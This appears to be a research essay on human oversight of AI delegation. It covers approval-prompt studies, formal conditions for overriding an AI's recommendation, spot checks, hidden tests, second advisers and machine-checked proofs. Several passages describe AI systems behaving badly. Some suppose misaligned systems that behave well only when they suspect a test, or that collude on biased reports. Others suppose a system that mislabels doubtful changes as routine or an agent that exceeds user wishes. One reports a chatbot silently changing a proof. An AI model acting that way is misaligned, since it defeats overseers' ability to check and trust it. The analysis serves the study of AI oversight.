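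This is the clearest evidence of too much deference in the literature covered here, but it has obvious limits. The testers weren't working on their own code, and they lost nothing by approving. The company was also arguing for its own product, which had just replaced the prompts. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans used the classifier unless users had chosen otherwise. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its other apps.

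The comparison also depends on what counts as dangerous. In Anthropic's earlier account, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. These cases are subtler than a planted command. The company wrote that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for anybody who carefully checks every action by hand. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if they review such changes much more carefully than the testers did.

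Field data show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety checks had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those under the classifier. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two arrangements, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

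### Overseeing research

In Anthropic's own research, people supervise much larger pieces of work. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" some of its AI research and development under human supervision, and put the share at 26 per cent for August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so anyone who doubts the models' judgement has the same reason to doubt the figure.

The measure doesn't show whether supervisors defer too much or too little, because it covers who leads the work, not what the supervisors do. A researcher who redirects Claude every day and one who approves whatever it produces could both be supervising work that Claude leads. Telling them apart would require knowing how often supervisors changed a project's direction and whether the changes improved the project.

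### Rational deference, misjudged alignment or lapsed attention

Rational deference explains much of this behaviour. The principals in Zurich followed recommendations when they knew nothing and ignored them when they knew better. The managers in Amsterdam who delegated gave workers less freedom as conflict became more likely, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than commands. Even approving commands unread can be reasonable. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds, a user spends nearly three hours reading for each dangerous command she might stop. That is well worth the time if the worst outcome is a lost customer database, but not if it is a lost scratch file.

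This account fits the testers' failure only if we consider what the testers themselves stood to gain or lose. They had no reward for catching the command and no code of their own at risk. The employees in Huang and colleagues' model who submit AI output unread are in a similar position. An organization that relies on reviewers who don't bear the consequences of a bad approval should expect this behaviour even from people who fully understand the risk.

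Misjudged alignment is harder to find in the coding data. A user who assumed that the agent's goals matched hers would have little reason to read its commands, but she would also have little reason to reject two plans in five. Misjudged alignment is a more plausible explanation when choices depend on taste, such as how much risk to take with one's savings. A person who lets an AI make such a choice may never discover that it chose differently from how she would have, because the difference doesn't cause an obvious failure like a failed test or a deleted database.

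The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain this decline, but so could other things. The testers who answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and anybody who has approved 50 harmless commands has some reason to expect another. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because five testers in six approved the dangerous command even when they were fresh. If they had all kept up the early rate, they would have caught about 17 per cent overall instead of 13.6.

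Shorter sessions or fewer prompts would therefore not have made these testers effective overseers. Most of them either weren't reading the prompts from the start or read them without recognizing the danger. An experiment that paid testers for each dangerous command they stopped, and charged them for blocking safe ones, would help show which. If the catch rate rose sharply, the testers had been saving effort, and better incentives would improve oversight. If it stayed near 14 per cent, they lacked the knowledge to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, and more attention would not have helped.

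## What kind of checking restores control

Anthropic's testers could read every command and had a button to reject it, yet 86 per cent of them approved a dangerous one. A check gives an overseer control of a decision only if its result could change what she does. A report that arrives after an irreversible step can't do this. Even a real test can fall short, because an overseer who reasons correctly will sometimes approve a change that failed it.

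### When a failed test justifies an override

When the maintainer's system has a bias of 1, 625 of every 1,000 changes it recommends are good and 375 are bad. If she has a test that is right 60 per cent of the time, for good and bad changes alike, 225 of the bad changes and 250 of the good ones will fail it. Rejecting everything that failed would lose more good changes than it avoided bad ones, so she should ignore the test. If the test is right 70 per cent of the time, about 263 bad changes and 188 good ones will fail, and she should act on it. She should act on a test only if it is right more than 62.5 per cent of the time, which is the share of recommended changes that are good.

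The general condition needs four numbers. Let q be the probability that a recommended change is good. Let d be the share of bad recommended changes that fail the check, and f the share of good ones that fail it. Let k be the loss from accepting a bad change, measured in multiples of the gain from accepting a good one. She should reject a change that has failed the check if

(1 − q)·d·k > q·f

or, rearranged,

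d/f > q / ((1 − q)·k)

The left side is how many times more often bad changes fail than good ones. The right side is the odds that the recommendation was right, divided by the relative cost of a bad acceptance. If the check is right with the same probability r for good and bad changes, then d is r, f is 1 − r, and the condition becomes

r > q / (q + (1 − q)·k)

The table shows how accurate such a check must be.

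| Recommended changes that are good | Bad acceptance costs 1 | Bad acceptance costs 5 | Bad acceptance costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5 per cent | 62.5 per cent | She rejects without a check | She rejects without a check |
| 95 per cent | 95 per cent | 79 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 99 per cent | 95 per cent | 91 per cent |

When the loss from accepting bad advice equals the gain from accepting good advice, a reviewer must be right more than 95 per cent of the time to justify overruling a system that is right 95 per cent of the time. A reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time can therefore justify overruling the first system in the table but not the second. She can justify overruling the second only if the loss is more than about twice the gain.

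A check can be useful even if it misses most bad changes. Suppose a test catches a fifth of them but fails only one in 200 good changes. Bad changes then fail it 40 times as often as good ones, well above the ratio of 19 required when the system is 95 per cent reliable. A maintainer working with a very reliable system should therefore look for tests that almost never fail good changes, even if they miss many bad ones.

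Overturning a recommendation to reject takes a more accurate check than overturning an approval. Only about 15 per cent of the changes that the biased system advises against are good, so a check must be right more than 85 per cent of the time before a pass justifies accepting one. A check that is right 80 per cent of the time can overturn the system's approvals but not its rejections.

A test should be judged by its accuracy on the changes the system recommends. If the system has filtered out the obvious failures, the bad changes that remain are probably hard to detect, and a test that is right about 80 per cent of all changes may be right about a much smaller share of these.

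The maintainer also needs to know q, which depends on a bias she can't look up, but for a single decision her average estimate is enough. Suppose the system is equally likely to be right 95 per cent or 55 per cent of the time, which averages 75 per cent. If a recommendation fails a check that is right 80 per cent of the time, she is justified in overriding it. The failure is also evidence that she has the less reliable version, which fails about twice as often. After one failure, her estimate for the next recommendation should fall to 68 per cent.

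All of this assumes that the adviser's behaviour is fixed. A system that anticipated the check might change its recommendations, which would change q.

### What a check is worth when the decision is a quantity

The finance officer can adjust a figure by any amount, so her case turns on cost. Suppose an audit would tell her the right reserve exactly, and let c be its cost in the same units as her loss. If she audits every decision, she loses c each time and nothing else. If she lets the system decide, she loses b². Auditing every decision beats full delegation only if

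c < b²

At a bias of 0.1, the limit on what she should pay for an audit is 0.01. If a reserve that is ten percentage points off costs the city $50,000, she should pay less than $50,000 for the audit. Halving the bias cuts the limit to a quarter, because the loss grows with the square of the reserve's distance from the right level.

The most an audit can be worth depends on what the officer would do without it. If she can't promise to leave the system alone, she gets only ordinary advice and loses 0.031, so an audit is worth up to three times as much to her. If the system adds either 0.02 or 0.18 to the truth, at even odds, she can subtract the average and lose 0.0064, so an audit is worth at most that for one decision. But a single audit would also reveal which figure the system adds, and she could subtract it in later years without another audit, as long as the bias stayed the same.

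A rough audit is worth less. If it only narrows the right share to a range 0.2 wide, she still loses 0.0033 on average when she picks the midpoint, so she should pay at most 0.0067 for the audit.

### An overseer with evidence of her own

The second half of *Accept or Reject* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) drops the assumption that the principal knows nothing about the project. The principal and the agent each receive a separate noisy signal about it, and the agent takes into account what the principal might know. In the paper's worked example, a project is as likely to be good as bad, the stakes are equal, and the agent gains 1.8 from a good project while the principal gains 1.

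Suppose the project is a software change. In this example the maintainer's signal can be read directly as a probability: a signal of 0.3 means that, on her evidence alone, the change has a 30 per cent chance of being good. In equilibrium she does one of three things:

- If her own evidence puts the chance below 37.5 per cent, she rejects the change whatever the system recommends.
- If it puts the chance above 87.5 per cent, she accepts it whatever the system recommends.
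- In between, she follows the recommendation.

She follows the system on half of all changes and decides the rest herself, rejecting three eighths of the total and accepting one eighth. The lower threshold is again the override condition. Five in eight of the changes that the system recommends are good, so she overrules a recommendation when, on her own evidence, the change has more than a five in eight chance of being bad.

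The system's recommendation matters only when her evidence is inconclusive. Acting alone, the system would accept any change with at least a 36 per cent chance on its own evidence. But when she is undecided, her evidence is fairly favourable on average, because she has already rejected the worst cases. The system therefore recommends any change with at least a 25 per cent chance on its own evidence.

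If the maintainer hands over the decision whenever her own evidence is inconclusive, which *Accept or Reject* calls conditional delegation, the result is the same as if she took accept-or-reject advice. Advice does better once the system can grade its recommendations. An informed maintainer can use graded advice, but the earlier maintainer, who knew nothing, could not, because the system would have strongly recommended every change that served its goals. Suppose the system has doubts about a change, and accepting it would serve the system's goals only if the maintainer's own evidence is good. A weak recommendation then serves the system better than a strong one, because she follows a weak one only if her evidence gives the change a chance of at least 84 per cent, but a strong one from 37 per cent up.

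The table gives her average payoff per change in this example.

| Arrangement | Maintainer's payoff |
|---|---|
| The system decides every change | 0.230 |
| She decides from her own evidence alone | 0.250 |
| A change goes in only if both approve | 0.287 |
| Accept-or-reject advice, or conditional delegation | 0.297 |
| Advice in three grades | 0.300 |
| She commits in advance to lower thresholds, both for following the system and for accepting on her own | 0.303 |
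| She sees the system's evidence directly | 0.333 |

Advice strictly beats delegation, but its margin over conditional delegation is tiny here. Most of her gain comes from having evidence and using it. Requiring both to approve is a common safeguard, but it does worse than advice for two reasons. She can no longer accept a change on strong evidence of her own when the system objects, and the system approves changes more readily when she can still block them.

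Commitment helps her because it changes what the system does. If she promises to follow its recommendations down to 29 per cent and to accept without one from 75 per cent, it raises its own threshold from 25 to 34 per cent. Her checks are worth less the better the system anticipates them. A system that didn't think strategically, and recommended whatever it would have accepted alone, would be worth 0.307 to her without any promise, which is more than she gets by committing.

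### Sources of independent evidence

In this model, the maintainer receives a signal that is free and independent of the system. Real overseers have to find a source for such evidence, and each source fails in a different way.

#### Spot checks

An overseer who examines one decision in ten directly controls only the decisions she examines. Her checks affect the rest only if they teach her something about the system, or if the chance of being checked changes how the system behaves.

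What a manager learns from checking depends on which results she records. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) describes a reviewer who checks and corrects some of an AI's outputs, and it distinguishes the AI's success rate before correction from the quality of the finished work. Suppose 62.5 per cent of a system's changes are good and a reviewer fixes 80 per cent of the bad ones, so that 92.5 per cent of the finished work is right. A manager who looked only at the finished work might decide that the system no longer needed a reviewer, and quality would fall back to 62.5 per cent.

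Advice can improve when the adviser expects it to be checked. Dessein (2007), in *Why a Group Needs a Leader*, models a committee in which two members each have an idea. Each member prefers his own idea, and only he knows how good it is. The members can claim anything about their ideas, and the committee can then spend time on a discussion that may reveal how good the ideas are. When one of the two is the leader and his idea is the default, the other speaks up only if he is convinced that his is clearly better, because a weak proposal would probably not survive discussion. With a majority vote there is no default, so both push their ideas however good or bad they are, and their claims carry little or no information.

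Dessein assumes that the committee can't commit itself in advance to a discussion that won't be worth holding when the time comes. This limits what spot checks can do. Suppose a perfect check of a software change costs the maintainer a twentieth of what a bad acceptance would cost her. If her checks brought the share of bad changes among the system's recommendations below one in 20, checking would no longer be worth it. She would stop, and a system that responded to that would start recommending worse changes again. She can avoid this only by making the checks impossible to skip, for example with automated tests that run on every change.

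Some spot checks fail because the person doing them can't tell good output from bad. An organization can test for this by planting known errors, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

#### Outcomes

A maintainer who later learns whether each accepted change worked gets evidence that the system didn't write. This evidence comes too late to affect the change, unless she can still revert it, but it helps her estimate q.

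Estimating the success rate takes many cases. If five in eight of a system's accepted changes are good, a record of 25 outcomes could easily show a success rate anywhere between 44 and 81 per cent. With 400 outcomes, the range narrows to between 58 and 67 per cent. A busy software project might collect that many in a few months. A finance officer who sets one reserve a year will never collect that many, and her system will have changed many times before she has even ten.

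Outcomes also leave out the changes she rejected. If the system advises against good changes and she follows its advice, nobody runs them, so its record includes the bad changes it recommended but not the good ones it advised against.

#### Tests that look like real work

An overseer can test an AI with tasks whose answers she already knows. A misaligned system could easily pass these tests if it recognized them, so Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) propose not revealing which tasks are tests and which are real. According to Fudenberg and Liang's summary of the result, an overseer who can run enough tests on an AI with imperfect recall can do as well as if she knew which systems to trust. Some misaligned systems misbehave during a test and reveal themselves, and others behave well to avoid being caught.

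Invented numbers can illustrate both effects. Suppose there are 99 tests for every real task. A system that misbehaves at random on 5 per cent of its tasks has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing all 99 tests. A calculating system might gain 10 by misbehaving on a real task and lose 1 if the task turns out to be a test. By misbehaving, it would gain 0.1 and lose 0.99 per task on average, so it behaves.

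Forgetting matters because a system that remembered 99 tests could infer that the next task was real. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) argues more generally that safety evaluations work only if the agent can't tell a simulation from real use, which also requires it to forget whether it has been in a simulation before. A language model that starts each session afresh forgets more easily than any human adviser could, but making the simulation convincing is harder. A test version of the reserve decision would need a city's worth of plausible records with no sign that somebody made them up. Somebody would also have to know the right answer, and nobody does for the decisions on which the overseer most needs help.

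#### A second adviser

Krishna and Morgan (2001) and Battaglini (2002) studied decision-makers who consult more than one expert. A second adviser could help in the reserve decision. In a simple case, two systems both lean 0.1 high, both have correctly identified the right share as 0.30, and neither sees the other's report. The officer announces that she will adopt the lower of the two figures. If one system reports 0.30, the other cannot raise the share by reporting 0.40, since she will adopt 0.30 anyway. It is an equilibrium for both to report honestly.

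But so are two reports of 0.40. Each system then gets the reserve it wants, so neither has a reason to report less. Two systems from the same developer, trained on the same feedback, could easily settle on these reports without communicating. If one system were biased toward high reserves and the other toward low ones, they would not share this interest, and a gap between their reports would at least show the officer that something was wrong.

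Shared errors make a check less useful in a similar way. Suppose the maintainer gets a second opinion on each recommended change from a system that is right 80 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent of the first system's, acting on its objections raises her payoff from 0.13 to 0.22 per change. If it instead repeats the first system's verdict nine times in ten and forms its own view the other time, its objections are still worth acting on, but they are a tenth as frequent, so the gain is a tenth as large.

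The greater danger is that she misreads agreement. If two systems independently recommend a change, the probability that it is good is 87 per cent. If the second system is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 62.5 per cent. An overseer who can't tell which case she is in may feel most confident when the second opinion adds nothing, much like the radiologists who counted the same shadow twice.

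#### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics offers the strongest check available on an AI's work. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hasn't released. The manuscripts came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version.

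A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others.

Like the maintainer, a mathematician who wants to build on one of these results has a recommendation from a system she can't question. If the theorem has a Lean proof, and she has satisfied herself that the Lean statement expresses the theorem she cares about, the model's reliability no longer matters. A false theorem would have almost no chance of passing, so d/f is enormous. If there is no Lean proof, she learns little from its absence, since the result may be true but not yet formalized. She again has to judge the manuscript by its source or read it herself.

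Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he worries about errors in the majority that lack Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, and OpenAI says there are thousands. Seeing those failures would help readers estimate how far to trust the unverified results. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

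Lean verifies the formal proof, which may differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement about a cubic polynomial and a wrong proof that mixed up how often each root occurs. They asked it to write that argument in Lean. It used the correct roots without mentioning the change and returned a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

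Bastounis and colleagues found similar gaps in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One estimate in OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the matching Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

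Whether this matters depends on the decision. A mathematician can rely on the Lean proof if she only needs to know that the theorem is true, but not if she wants to reuse the paper's estimate in her own work, because the computer never checked that estimate.

A correct proof doesn't show that the question was worth asking. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found only seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. Some mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the problems itself, because they doubt that anybody at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model gained some real authority over what people in their field spend their time on, even where every proof is correct.

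In software, a proof can show that code meets a written specification, but the maintainer still has to judge whether the specification describes what the project needs. No proof is possible for the city's reserve, because the right share depends on next year's tax receipts and on how much risk the city should take.

Outsiders sometimes cannot check a result at all. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Until they publish it, other mathematicians can only decide how much to trust OpenAI and the physicists.

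### Checking only where it pays

One objection is that people delegate to avoid the effort of finding out. In He and colleagues' model of delegation, the user must spend attention to learn what decision she faces, and she hands the decision to an AI to avoid doing so. If she spends that attention anyway to check the AI, she might as well have decided for herself.

The objection is weaker where checking the work takes much less effort than doing it. For example, a computer can check a Lean proof that no mathematician has time to read. The objection is strongest for decisions like the reserve, where verifying the figure means redoing the analysis.

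For everything in between, the overseer can check only the decisions where a review is worth most. Suppose a system's recommendations are right 95 per cent of the time and the maintainer's own reviews 90 per cent. The table shows what a review is worth as the loss from a bad acceptance rises, with the gain from a good change still at 1.

| Cost of a bad acceptance | Best decision without a review | Payoff without a review | Payoff if she acts on the review | Value of the review |
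|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept | 0.90 | 0.85 | None |
| 10 | Accept | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 100 | Reject | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 200 | Reject | 0 | −0.15 | None |

For ordinary changes the review is worthless, since she would reject more good changes than bad ones. It becomes useful when the loss from accepting a bad change is a little more than twice the gain from a good one. Suppose the effort of each review is equivalent to a loss of 0.2, and five of every 100 recommended changes touch the payment code, where a mistake means a loss of 10. If she reviewed all 100 and acted on the results only where they helped, her effort would total 20 and she would gain less than 2. If she reviewed only the five, her effort would total 1 for the same gain.

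The last row complicates the usual advice to reserve human review for the most serious decisions. When the harm from accepting a bad change is more than about 171 times the gain from accepting a good one, passing this review isn't enough evidence to accept a change. She should reject such changes until she has a better check. She might also remove the system's ability to take irreversible actions, such as deleting a city's only copy of its tax records.

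Reversible decisions need less checking in advance. If the decision-maker can undo a bad change after a week, the loss is a week's harm plus the work of reverting it, and she can judge the change by its outcome. This works only if somebody looks at the outcome, which people do less as a system improves.

Somebody also has to decide which decisions are serious enough to review. If the system sorts its own proposals into routine and serious, a biased system could label its most doubtful changes routine, and the maintainer would review the wrong ones. She can avoid this with a rule that she can apply without understanding the change, such as reviewing everything that touches payments, passwords or stored data. The rule will miss some dangerous changes and catch many harmless ones, but the system can't exempt a change from it by describing the change as routine.
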